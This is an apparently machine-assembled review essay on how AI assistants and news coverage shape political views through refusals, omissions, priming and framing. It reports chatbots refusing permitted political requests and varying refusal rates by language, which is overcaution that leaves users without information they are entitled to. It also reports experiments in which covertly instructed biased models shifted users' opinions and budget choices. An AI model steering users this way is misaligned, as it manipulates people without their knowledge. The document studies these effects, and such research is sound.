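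The American models' results suggest that the problem isn't confined to companies under Chinese law. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found a similar pattern for other countries in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders, sending the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries that restrict political speech and 14% of those about five freer ones.

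Models differed widely around this average. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write any of five flyers criticising Xi Jinping, but wrote all five about Donald Trump. The Board used few prompts and doesn't claim to know the cause, which could be training data, deliberate restrictions or an attempt to protect users from prosecution.

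### Elections and languages

Chatbots also decline to answer questions about elections in democracies, and how often they do so depends heavily on the language. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) measured how often Microsoft Copilot's safeguards intervened when users asked about elections. For the European Parliament election, the safeguards intervened on 93% of prompts in English and 23% in Greek. For the US election, the rates ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. Compared with German speakers, English speakers may have been much better protected from errors, but they may also have been denied more useful information.

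Damião and colleagues found much lower refusal rates with their own questions. Copilot refused 20% of those about the European election and none about the American one. ChatGPT refused some of the European questions when the researchers entered them manually, and none when they used the API. They report that ChatGPT refused 10% of the manual questions overall, but their breakdown by country shows 50% in four of the five countries. These figures are hard to reconcile, so only the contrast between manual entry and the API seems safe to use.

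*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on Switzerland's national referendums. The amount of context in a prompt mattered as much as its language in determining whether they took a position. Gemini refused to take a position on 98% of the votes when the prompt was brief and in German, but on only 13% when the researchers supplied full context. It refused 54% in Romansh, the smallest national language. Grok refused 50–73% of the longer prompts in French and 22–27% in German. Declining to say how to vote differs from omitting facts about a referendum, and many people would want an assistant to decline. But it is hard to justify different rules for French and German speakers voting on the same question.

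The language of a question can change what an answer contains even when the assistant doesn't refuse. Osmonbekov describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In a further test with 6,051 prompts about 37 countries, models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in those countries' main languages than in English.

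Censorship of news and social media probably causes some of this difference. If censors have removed accounts of a protest from Chinese websites, a model learns less about the protest from Chinese text and has less to include in a Chinese answer, even if its developer removed nothing. However, a more favourable answer might also contain extra praise or a false claim, so the *Nature* results don't show how much of the difference comes from omission alone.

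### What readers do with half the information

Few experiments remove information from a text and measure what readers then believe. Hunter Gehlbach, Carly Robinson and Angus Fletcher ran one of the closest in 2024, with 1,261 participants and a hypothetical decision about whether to merge two organisations or keep them separate. According to beSpacific's *The illusion of information adequacy*, a control group received all the information about the decision, while other participants received about half of it. Each half favoured one option.

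People who had read only one side thought they knew enough to decide. Temple Law's *Of Course Half the Information Is Enough* reports that they were also significantly more confident than those who had read everything. According to *Think Your Opinion Must Be Right?*, many were willing to change their minds when the researchers later gave them the other side, so the missing arguments did matter to them.

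This supports the arithmetic's assumption that readers don't allow for what they haven't been told. But the experiment removed a whole side of the argument, whereas a typical assistant's answer might leave out one point in five. The British Psychological Society adds that future studies could look at subjects people already know or care about, where they would be better able to notice a gap.

A field experiment with television viewers is more realistic but less precise. In 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited roughly 800 regular Fox News viewers and assigned more than 300 of them to a treatment group, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). They paid this group to watch CNN instead for 30 days. EGAP's *Priority Theme Spotlight* reports that the switch affected viewers' beliefs, attitudes and sense of which issues were important.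 Broockman and Kalla attribute this partly to "partisan coverage filtering", meaning that each network reports the information that helps its own side. The viewers who switched also encountered different presenters, guests and arguments, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of what Fox had left out.

No published experiment seems to have removed a single consideration from an assistant's answer and measured the effect on readers' beliefs. The experiment on ranked-choice voting came fairly close, but it changed which information people received as well as which they missed. A cleaner test would give everyone an answer of the same length, but half of them would get neutral background on the bill in place of the paragraph about tenants. Researchers could then ask readers what they think of the bill, what they think would happen to tenants, and whether they want to know anything else.

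### Visible gaps and the follow-up question

If an assistant refuses to answer, the resident knows she hasn't received an answer. She can try a search engine, another assistant or a newspaper, and she may wonder why the subject is off limits. If it instead covers only rents and traffic in four fluent paragraphs, she has no such sign that something is missing. In the weighted sum, a refusal leaves her view of the bill unchanged, while the incomplete answer may change it.

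Audits that count only refusals will miss deflections and omissions, which users are also most likely to miss. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models often deflected instead of refusing, either by directing users to official channels or by giving heavily qualified replies that didn't provide the help requested. Such replies made up 23% of the Chinese-language answers and 2% of the English ones, though the coding of the Chinese answers was still preliminary. Noels and colleagues found a similar pattern in Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, which seldom refused to describe Chinese political figures but often left information out when it described them.

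Even a visible refusal can mislead users about its cause. The Oversight Board received refusals from some models that cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models then generated flyers criticising leaders of freer countries. The Board wants companies to tell users when a law, company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and to identify the restriction. Such notices would help with deliberate restrictions but not with gaps that a model has learned from its training data, because the company may not know those gaps exist.

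People who think these concerns are exaggerated can reply that users can ask an assistant follow-up questions, which is a real advantage over a newspaper. This works well if the resident already has the missing subject in mind. Someone who has read about evictions can type "What about existing tenants?" and get a full answer in seconds. But if the assistant's answer is the only thing she has read about the bill, she may have no reason to think of tenants.

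She could instead ask what the answer left out, which requires no knowledge of the subject. If the assistant omitted tenants only to save space, it will probably mention them now. But if an operator has told it not to discuss them, or its training data rarely connect building rules with evictions, the second answer may leave them out too. She also may not think to ask, since the participants in Gehlbach's experiment felt that half the information was enough.

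Suppose, using invented numbers, that omitting the tenants shifts readers' views by 0.6 points on average, that one reader in ten asks what is missing, and that the assistant supplies it half the time. Only one reader in twenty then gets the missing information, so the average shift falls from 0.6 to 0.57 points. Follow-up questions can remove most of the effect only if most readers ask them and the assistant usually supplies what is missing.

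Pan and Xu expect these omissions to harm mainly people who know little about politics. Well-informed users often ask sensitive questions to test a model and learn little from the reply, while less informed users are looking for the facts it leaves out. Bilingual users can ask the same question in both languages and compare the answers.

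## How an answer changes the criteria people judge by

An answer about the housing bill might also change how a resident judges the governor, even if it never mentions her. If a pollster calls that evening to ask how the governor is doing, housing may count for more in the resident's reply than it would have the day before, because reading about rents has brought the issue to mind. This effect is called priming, and it can occur without the resident learning anything new about the governor.

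Take a voter who rates a president +2 on the economy and −3 on security. If the economy has a weight of 0.7 and security 0.3, her overall rating is +0.5. After weeks of security news the weights might be 0.4 and 0.6, which would bring her rating down to −1.0. With w as the weight of the economy, her rating is

A = 2w − 3(1 − w) = 5w − 3

so she approves of the president whenever w is above 0.6. The 5 is the gap between her two scores, and it determines how much priming can do. A voter who gave the president the same score on both issues would rate him the same whatever the news covered.

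If a neighbour has the same scores swapped, −3 on the economy and +2 on security, the same change in weights raises his overall rating from −1.5 to 0, and the average of the two voters stays at −0.5. An approval poll can therefore miss priming completely. Researchers instead measure how well people's ratings of a president on one issue predict their overall ratings of him, because that link should become stronger when the issue gains weight.

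### The edited newscasts

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, tested agenda-setting and priming together by editing the news. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to visit converted offices at Yale on six consecutive days. Participants filled in questionnaires on the first and last days, and on the four days between they watched what they thought was a recording of the previous evening's network news. The researchers had removed some stories from the middle of most of these programmes and inserted real ones from an archive.

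The first experiment, in November 1980, compared 13 people who saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence with 15 who saw none. In the second, in February 1981, 15 people saw 17 minutes about defence, 14 saw 15 minutes about pollution, and 15 saw 21 minutes about inflation. Each group's newscasts left out the other two problems.

Participants answered four questions about each problem, which together gave an importance score from 4 to 20. The researchers predicted each person's last score from their first, then measured how far the actual score was from the prediction. In the first experiment, people who had seen the defence stories scored defence 0.90 points above the prediction, and it rose from sixth to second place among eight problems. The control group scored it 0.79 below. In the second experiment, the pollution group scored pollution 1.53 points above the prediction,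 and it rose from fifth place to second. The defence group scored defence 0.76 above, and it rose from sixth to fourth. The inflation stories had no clear effect on importance, probably because inflation started at 18.5 out of 20.

To measure priming, Iyengar and colleagues asked participants to rate Jimmy Carter on each problem and overall. Carter had just lost the presidential election, and by the second experiment he had left office. The table gives the correlation between the two ratings, adjusted for party identification.

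| Problem | People who saw stories about it | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, first experiment | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Defence, second experiment | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pollution | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Inflation | 0.63 | 0.39 |

All four differences are in the direction that priming predicts. The inflation result is the most interesting because viewers did not come to see inflation as more important, yet their view of Carter's economic management became a better predictor of their overall view of him. If that is not chance, priming can happen without any change in the importance people report. Accessibility could explain this, since even when everyone already considers a problem serious, it can come to mind more easily for some people than for others.

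Chance is hard to rule out with groups this small. A standard test for comparing correlations suggests that only the second defence result would be surprising on its own. The test also assumes that participants were independent, but the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people, who sometimes chatted during the news. The researchers expected priming to be weaker for ratings of Carter's competence than for ratings of his overall performance, and weakest for his integrity. In the second experiment, the average gap between the groups was 0.27 for overall performance and about 0.15 each for competence and integrity. The first experiment contradicted the prediction about competence, with a correlation of 0.03 among people who had seen the defence stories and 0.58 among those who had not.

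In the second experiment, the more participants reported objecting to the stories as they watched, the less the problem gained in importance for them (a correlation of −0.40). Politically knowledgeable people raised the most objections. How much people remembered of the stories did not explain who changed their priorities. The effects lasted at least a day, since the final questionnaire came that long after the last newscast.

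### Reagan and the Iran-Contra affair

A scandal in 1986 let researchers look for priming in ordinary news. Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran and diverted the money to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. *Altering the Foundations of Support for the President Through Priming* (Krosnick and Kinder, 1990) used interviews from the 1986 National Election Study to compare the basis of Reagan's support before and after the disclosure. After it, people's opinions about intervention in Central America counted for more in how they judged him.

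The pattern broadly matched the theory's predictions. Priming was greatest for the opinions closest to the news, and greater for judgments of Reagan's overall performance than of his character. It was also more apparent among political novices than among experts, which fits the New Haven finding about objections.

The affair is better evidence than the newscasts of what real coverage does, but it is a less clean test of whether people change the weight they give each criterion. People learn new things about a president from a scandal, so their scores for him can change at the same time as the weights. Opinions of Reagan may also have shaped opinions of intervention, which would strengthen the link between the two. His admirers may have come to support intervention because he did, and his critics may have turned against it for the same reason.

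### Adopting a leader's position

Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, argued that much of the evidence for priming had this problem. When an issue is in the news, people learn where the parties and candidates stand on it, and many then adopt the position of the politician they already prefer. Their opinion on the issue now matches their opinion of the politician more closely, as it would after priming, but this is because they changed their opinion on the issue rather than how much weight they give it when judging the politician.

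The housing bill shows how similar the two can look. Suppose the governor supports the bill, and a pollster interviews 100 residents before it becomes news. Fifty support the bill and 50 oppose it, and half of each group approves of the governor. After a month of coverage, 70% of the bill's supporters approve of her, compared with 30% of its opponents.

Priming would produce this result if ten supporters of the bill began to approve of her and ten opponents stopped approving. But the figures would be the same if ten people who approved of her dropped their opposition to the bill and ten who disapproved of her dropped their support for it. A single survey taken after the coverage cannot show which of these happened.

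Panel data come from repeated interviews with the same people, so a researcher can sort residents by what they thought of the bill before the coverage, then look at their later approval of the governor.

| Approval of the governor after the coverage | If priming occurred | If people adopted her position |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who support the bill now | 70% | 70% |
| Among those who oppose it now | 30% | 30% |
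| Among those who supported it in the first interview | 70% | 50% |
| Among those who opposed it in the first interview | 30% | 50% |

If housing now counts for more in how people judge the governor, their original opinions of the bill should predict approval better than before. If people have instead adopted the governor's position, only their new opinions should predict approval better. Lenz applied this reasoning to four cases that earlier researchers had attributed to priming. He found little evidence of priming in any of them, but a good deal of evidence that people had learned where politicians stood and then adopted those positions.

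Lenz's later book, *Follow the Leader?*, extended the argument to wars, disasters, and economic booms and busts in several countries. He found that voters do judge politicians on their performance but rarely switch to the candidate who agrees with them on a policy, even when the policy becomes very prominent. *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a news report on the book, mentions that campaign debates about Social Security, health care and defence rarely seem to matter to voters.

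The New Haven experiments partly avoid this objection because they asked how well Carter had handled each problem, not whether people agreed with his policies. But ratings of performance have a similar weakness. Someone who dislikes a president and has just watched a week of stories about weak defences may conclude that he must have handled defence badly. This inference, called projection, would also raise the correlations in the table. Hart and Middleton (2014), in *Priming Under Fire*, used a survey experiment to test priming and projection together. They found that approval on the issue affected overall approval, as priming predicts, and not the other way round.

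Other researchers have studied who is open to priming. Matthews (2017), in *Issue Priming Revisited*, pointed out that Lenz's analyses largely excluded people who, in at least one interview, did not report voting or intending to vote for a major party. When he included them, he found clear evidence of priming on policy issues across six national elections. This is a strong reply because uncommitted voters have no preferred candidate to follow and are the people a campaign is most likely to move. Michael Tesler, in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (2014), argued that attention to an issue should prime attitudes people already hold firmly and change the ones they hold loosely, which would mean both sides could be right about different issues.

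A later replication makes the experimental evidence look less secure. In *Media Priming Effect*, Kobayashi, Miura and Inamasu (2017) repeated a 1984 follow-up to the New Haven work, this time with Japanese undergraduates and news about American bases in Okinawa. They registered their plan in advance, measured participants' views of the prime minister's handling of the issue before showing the news, and found no statistically significant priming. They suggest that the effect may depend on the population or the media environment. Together, these studies make priming plausible for judgments of performance and for uncommitted voters, but doubtful as an effect on everyone.

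Lenz's explanation may matter more for assistants than priming does. Pew Research Center found that most Americans who consulted chatbots about the 2026 midterms wanted to know where candidates stood. Learning those positions is the first step in Lenz's explanation, and an assistant that accurately lists them for a resident makes that step possible. If she then adopts her preferred candidate's view of the housing bill, the answer has led her to change her opinion without stressing or omitting anything, so it would be odd to call that steering by emphasis.

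### Criteria that the reader can see

When people ask an assistant to compare candidates or policies, it often lists the criteria outright. A resident who asks about two candidates for governor might get a table with rows for housing, taxes, crime and experience. These rows can affect her choice, but she can see which criteria the assistant has proposed, so she can object that experience doesn't matter to her or ask for a row on schools. This differs from priming in the psychological sense, where an issue gains weight because it is fresh in her mind and she doesn't connect the two.

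In Scheufele and Tewksbury's terms, a list of criteria works at least as much through applicability as through accessibility, because the answer presents the criteria as the relevant ones. Such a list should therefore have the most effect on someone who has not yet thought about what she wants from a governor. She may also trust it for the same reason readers trust an editor's choice of front-page stories.

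A reader can see the criteria without noticing how much weight each one has. If a table scores the president +2 on the economy and −3 on security, a reader who simply averages the rows may not notice that this gives the two criteria equal weight.

| Rows in the comparison | Weight of the economy | Weight of security | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy; security | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Jobs; prices; taxes; security | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.75 |
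| Economy; borders; policing; defence | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.75 |

The calculation assumes that the president's score is the same on every part of an issue. Each version would seem reasonable by itself, and nobody has to hide anything to produce them. But a reader of the second table may not notice that three of its four rows are about the economy, and would be unlikely to say the answer told her to care less about security. An auditor could look for this imbalance by counting how many rows an assistant gives each issue over many comparisons, which is easier than detecting what is fresh in a user's mind.

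### Biased models and a city budget

The closest experiment with a chatbot measured priorities directly. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States each complete two tasks with the help of GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a version of the model that hidden instructions had made liberal, conservative or neutral, and told them only that they would be working with AI language models. Participants had to send the model at least three messages and sent five on average.

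In one task, participants gave their opinion on an obscure policy, asked the model about it, then gave their opinion again. Conservatives usually support two of the four policies, covenant marriage (which makes divorce harder) and acting alone in foreign affairs. Liberals usually support the other two, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. Most people used the model like a search engine, and about 81% of first messages simply asked what the policy was.

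On the conservative policies, Democrats who talked to the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift, towards support, compared with Democrats who talked to the neutral one (a log-odds coefficient of 0.98). Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved the other way (−0.79). On the liberal policies, the conservative model reduced support by a similar amount in both parties, with the odds of a more conservative shift about four times as high (coefficients of about 1.4).

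The liberal model had no additional effect on views of the liberal policies, apparently because the neutral model had already moved people in both parties in that direction. Fisher and colleagues did not expect this. An answer can shift opinion even when nobody has asked the model to take a side, although a plain description of a little-known wildlife law might make most people like it better whoever wrote it.

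In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted a first budget to the model for feedback, discussed it, and then submitted a final one. The shares of a budget must add up to 100%, so they resemble the weights in the weighted sum. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, when people used a model from the opposite side, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

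| Sector | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (+2.6 to +7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (+1.7 to +5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (+0.8 to +5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans | +5.5 (+3.0 to +8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to +0.7) |

Democrats therefore moved about 8.5% of the budget out of education and welfare after a short conversation. These are changes from people's first budgets, so some might have happened with any feedback. Compared with the neutral group, four of the eight changes in the table are statistically significant at the usual threshold, as are 12 of the 16 across all combinations of party, model and sector.

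The transcripts give some idea of how the models did it. Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the conversations, and people who checked 5% of the labels agreed with about 95% of those. The three versions used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values or authority, though the difference only just missed significance (p = .07). Their framing differed clearly. The conservative model emphasised security, health and safety more than the neutral model did, while the liberal model differed from the neutral one most on fairness and economics. These differences are consistent with influence by emphasis but do not prove it, because the researchers randomised the model's politics and not its frames, and a biased model may also have made claims that a neutral one would not.

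A change in the budget is not necessarily priming either. Someone might cut welfare because it has become less important to her, which is a change of weight, or because the model convinced her that the money would be wasted, which is a change of value. Priming in the New Haven sense also requires an influence that people do not connect with the judgement they are making, but 48% of participants asked the model for its opinion of the budget, so many were receiving advice they had requested.

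About 54% of the people who used a biased model recognised the bias, and they shifted about as much as those who did not. But Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference. The comparison is also limited because people judged the model after talking to it, so those who noticed the bias may have differed from the rest in other ways or received more obviously biased answers. The researchers found some evidence that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were less affected, but only in a few of the comparisons.

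The study shows that a model can change people's priorities when someone instructs it to. It provides little evidence of how often default answers do so, because the researchers wrote topic-specific instructions to make the bias consistent. They also measured opinions immediately and used a single model, which companies have replaced several times since the study was published in 2024.

### From one topic to another

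Nobody seems to have tested whether a default answer on one topic changes later judgements on another. For example, a resident who asks an assistant about burglar alarms and reads a paragraph on local crime might give crime more weight when a pollster asks about the governor the next day. The research on news makes this conceivable but gives no strong reason to expect it, since even the New Haven viewers saw at least 15 minutes of stories.

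An effect that looks like priming could also occur without any change in the resident's mind. If she asks about burglar alarms and later asks the assistant, in the same conversation, to compare the candidates, the assistant may put crime first because its reply depends on the earlier exchange. Crime would then gain weight through the second answer, even if she had forgotten the first. To rule this out, an experiment on priming would have to collect the later judgement outside the chat.

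Researchers could ask volunteers to rate the governor overall and on several issues, then randomly assign them to ask an ordinary assistant a practical question about either crime or housing. A day later, the volunteers would rate the governor again in what appeared to be a separate survey. If asking about crime had led people to give it more weight, their crime ratings from before the conversation would predict their new overall ratings better than they would for people who had asked about housing. Using the earlier ratings would also guard against projection and against people who had adopted the governor's position.

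Such an experiment would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5. The groups in New Haven had 13 to 15. A company that runs an assistant could recruit that many users in an afternoon, but outside researchers would have to pay to recruit them.

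## Same facts in different words, and different facts given weight

Priming changes how much weight people give one issue relative to another, while framing affects how they judge a single issue. Equivalence framing puts the same fact in different words, such as "90% of tenants keep their homes" and "10% of tenants lose their homes", so a reader can work out one version from the other. Emphasis framing gives weight to different facts, so a reader can't work out what an answer about traffic contains from one that dwells on rents. A developer can largely prevent equivalence framing by having the assistant state both versions, but there is no neutral choice of emphasis.

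### The disease problem

The best-known example of equivalence framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. In a short classroom questionnaire, they asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. The questionnaire described the programmes' outcomes as lives saved for 152 students and as deaths for another 155.

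| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people are saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do (78%) |

Both rows describe the same two programmes. If 600 people are going to die and a programme saves 200 of them, 400 die. In either wording, the risky programme gives everyone a one-in-three chance of living, so on average it also saves 200 people (1/3 × 600). A student could reasonably prefer the certain result or the gamble, but a change in wording gives her no reason to switch.

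Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life counts for less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so 200 survivors are a gain, while "die" sets it at no deaths, so 400 deaths are a loss. For example, if the value of a gain or loss grows with the square root of the number of lives, the programmes compare as follows.

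| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 = 14.1 | 1/3 × √600 = 8.2 |
| Deaths | −√400 = −20.0 | 2/3 × −√600 = −16.3 |

The certain programme has the higher value in the first row and the risky one in the second. In the full theory, losses also count for more than equal gains, and decision weights replace probabilities, but the curve alone is enough to reverse the choice.

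The two wordings aren't strictly equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200. People may also learn something from a speaker's choice of words. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate instead of the death rate may be hinting that the operation is worth having, and a patient who picks up the hint isn't being irrational. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review the psychology of framing and ask whether framing effects threaten people's autonomy or are a rational response to differences in language. But an AI assistant may quote a survival rate only because the user's question mentioned survival, so a user who took that as encouragement would be misled by the wording of her own question.

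### How often rewording changes a choice

Wording usually matters less than the disease problem suggests. In a 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants, Anton Kühberger found an average framing effect of about 0.3 in Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. An effect of that size would mean, for instance, that 57% of people chose the certain option under one wording and 43% under the other. The disease problem's gap between 72% and 22% is about 1.2 on the same scale.

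The effect of equivalence framing also depends on the person and the setting. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) reviewed experiments in which the effect was weaker or absent when people took a moment to think before choosing, had to give a reason, or already had strong views. One team reproduced the disease result when they called the task a medical research problem, but found no effect when they called it a statistical one.

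Druckman also ran the disease problem with students whose party he knew. Some chose between programmes with neutral labels, as in the original, and others chose between a Democratic programme and a Republican one. The table shows how many chose the certain programme.

| Label on the certain programme | Lives saved | Deaths | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 68% | 24% | 44 points |
| The student's own party | 74% | 59% | 15 points |
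| The opposing party | 29% | 18% | 11 points |

With party labels, the students mostly followed their party, and the wording made much less difference. Each group had only 50 to 65 people, but the drop from 44 points is large. Druckman points out that following a party may simply expose people to a different kind of manipulation.

In politics, then, people often have a cue that matters more to them than whether a sentence mentions gains or losses. Someone who asks an assistant about an operation usually has no such cue, so equivalence framing is probably more of a concern in medical answers than in political ones. But a patient deciding about her own operation is likely to think harder than a student filling in a questionnaire, which should weaken the framing effect.

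### Stating a risk both ways

An assistant can avoid most equivalence framing by giving both versions. For an operation with a 90% five-year survival rate, it can write that of every 100 people who have the operation, 90 are alive five years later and 10 have died. The assistant still has to put one number first, but the reader doesn't have to do the subtraction, which people evidently tend not to do. Doctors need the fuller version too, since Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among physicians.

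Stating both versions also prevents the user's wording from determining the frame. A patient who asks about her chances of surviving an operation invites an answer about survival, while one who asks how dangerous it is invites an answer about deaths. The wording of a question can also change the assistant's advice. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that most of the language models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could reverse depending on whether the question asked about doing something or not doing it. Newer models might behave differently.

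Some statements look equivalent but are not. If a drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, an assistant could truthfully write that it halves the risk. That follows from the two figures, but a reader who is told only that the risk halves can't work out the figures, and she needs the starting risk to decide whether the drug is worth its side effects. A quick test for equivalence framing is whether each version can be worked out from the other.

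Changes to single words are harder to check. Druckman cites surveys from the mid-1970s in which 44–48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. Those two phrases seem to mean the same thing, but "poor people" and "people on welfare" do not, because many poor people receive no welfare. An assistant that replaces one with the other slightly changes the subject.

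A doctor wouldn't always choose the neutral wording. Beth Meyerowitz and Shelly Chaiken found in 1987 that women were more likely to examine their breasts for lumps after reading that skipping the examination lowers the chance of finding a treatable tumour than after reading that doing it raises the chance. A developer who thought these examinations worthwhile might prefer the more effective wording, and a health agency probably wouldn't object. But the developer would still be using the wording to steer users in a direction it had chosen for them.

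### The Klan rally

The classic experiment on emphasis framing is in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997). Participants watched one of two local television news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist organisation. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who watched the free-speech story were more tolerant of the Klan. A second experiment, which used a simulated electronic news service, produced the same result.

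The researchers also looked for the reason and found that participants who had seen different stories differed in how important they considered public order. The stories did not affect the relative accessibility of free speech and public order. In the weighted sum, a viewer who scores the rally at +3 for free speech and −3 for public order is undecided if the two count equally. If the story raises the weight of public order to 0.6 and so lowers that of free speech to 0.4, her judgement falls to −0.6, although she thinks no worse of the Klan than before.

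This finding supports Scheufele and Tewksbury's view that framing works mainly through applicability. Druckman reports that later experiments by Nelson, Oxley and others also found no evidence that accessibility explained framing. People seemed to think deliberately about which considerations mattered. That would give them some protection against manipulation, because a person weighing public order against free speech can decide that the story emphasizes the wrong one. The source of the frame seems to matter too. In later experiments with a Klan rally, *Who Said What?* found that people with a strong ideological identity responded only when the source shared their ideology.

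Emphasis can also change people's reasons without changing their conclusions. In research that Druckman describes, Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders asked white Americans about affirmative action, presenting it either as an undeserved advantage for black people or as discrimination against white people. Participants opposed it under both frames, but their opposition depended more on racial prejudice under the first and more on their own interests under the second. A poll that measured only support for affirmative action would not have detected this difference.

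### Whether emphasis framing is really framing

Some researchers think effects like the one in the Klan experiment should have a different name. Scheufele and Tewksbury had already objected that emphasis framing was too broad a category. In 2016, Scheufele, Michael Cacciatore and Shanto Iyengar went further and argued that researchers should return to defining framing by equivalence. Two stories that emphasise different things also contain different information, so an experiment that compares them can't show whether opinions changed because of the presentation or because people learned something. The story about public order, for instance, may have taught viewers that such rallies can become violent, which would change a value in the weighted sum as well as a weight.

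The usual reply is that communication outside the laboratory nearly always changes both the wording and the facts emphasized. Politicians on opposite sides of an issue rarely describe the same fact in logically equivalent ways. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found that people tended to support more government spending on the poor when a question presented it as helping the poor get ahead, and to oppose it when they were told it would mean higher taxes. Some participants probably hadn't thought about taxes until they read the question, while others already knew and needed only a reminder. If researchers restricted framing to equivalent descriptions, the concept would be clearer but would exclude most campaign communication.

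Druckman also thinks the difference matters for judging whether people are rational. Someone who supports a programme when told it leaves 95% of people employed, but opposes it when told it leaves 5% unemployed, has contradicted herself. But someone who changes her mind about a rally after hearing about public safety has taken account of "a substantively different consideration", and may have good grounds for doing so. Emphasis framing therefore shows that whoever chooses the considerations has some influence over reasonable people, not that people are irrational.

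How much framing influences people remains uncertain. A 2022 meta-analysis by Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner found that framing had medium-sized effects on political attitudes but negligible effects on behaviour. These averages are also open to the critics' objection, because they combine the effects of emphasis with those of any new information.

For someone worried about steering, it matters more whether emphasis can change opinions when the available facts stay the same than whether the effect is called framing. If emphasis can do this, publishing complete information will not be enough to prevent steering.

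### A summary above the same search results

One experiment with AI summaries comes close to answering that. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 US adults looked at a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order, four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The researchers had told GPT-4o to use only the 12 results and to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

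Every participant therefore had access to the same information, and a control group saw the results without any summary. The table shows the average difference from the control group on six-point scales. Positive numbers mean a more favourable view.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use the product | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 |
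| Views on policy | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 |

The two summaries moved attitudes in opposite directions, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The summary of harms seems to have had a wider effect, but the difference in persuasiveness was not statistically significant for any outcome. People also rated the summary of harms as more useful. Placing a summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no significant effect on the other two outcomes.

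These results are hard to explain by new information alone, because the control group could have read the same facts further down the page. But the two groups may not have read the same facts. Participants with a summary spent about as long on the page as those without one, so they may have read the summary and skimmed the results. If so, the summary would have determined which facts they learned, much as an assistant's answer does for a user who never follows the links.

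Xu and colleagues deliberately made their summaries one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show what summaries do by default. Some of the health claims were factually wrong, so it wasn't purely a test of emphasis among true statements either. The researchers corrected these claims for participants afterwards. Participants couldn't click on the results and hadn't chosen the subject. The study appeared as a preprint.

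### Four accounts of two protests

A test of default answers needs at least one group that reads what the model writes without being steered. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) included such a group in an experiment on American history. The study randomly assigned 1,912 people, chosen to resemble the US population, to read about two events. One was the Seattle General Strike, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days in February 1919. The other was the Third World Liberation Front's student protests of 1968, which called for courses on the history and culture of students of colour and led to the creation of ethnic studies departments.

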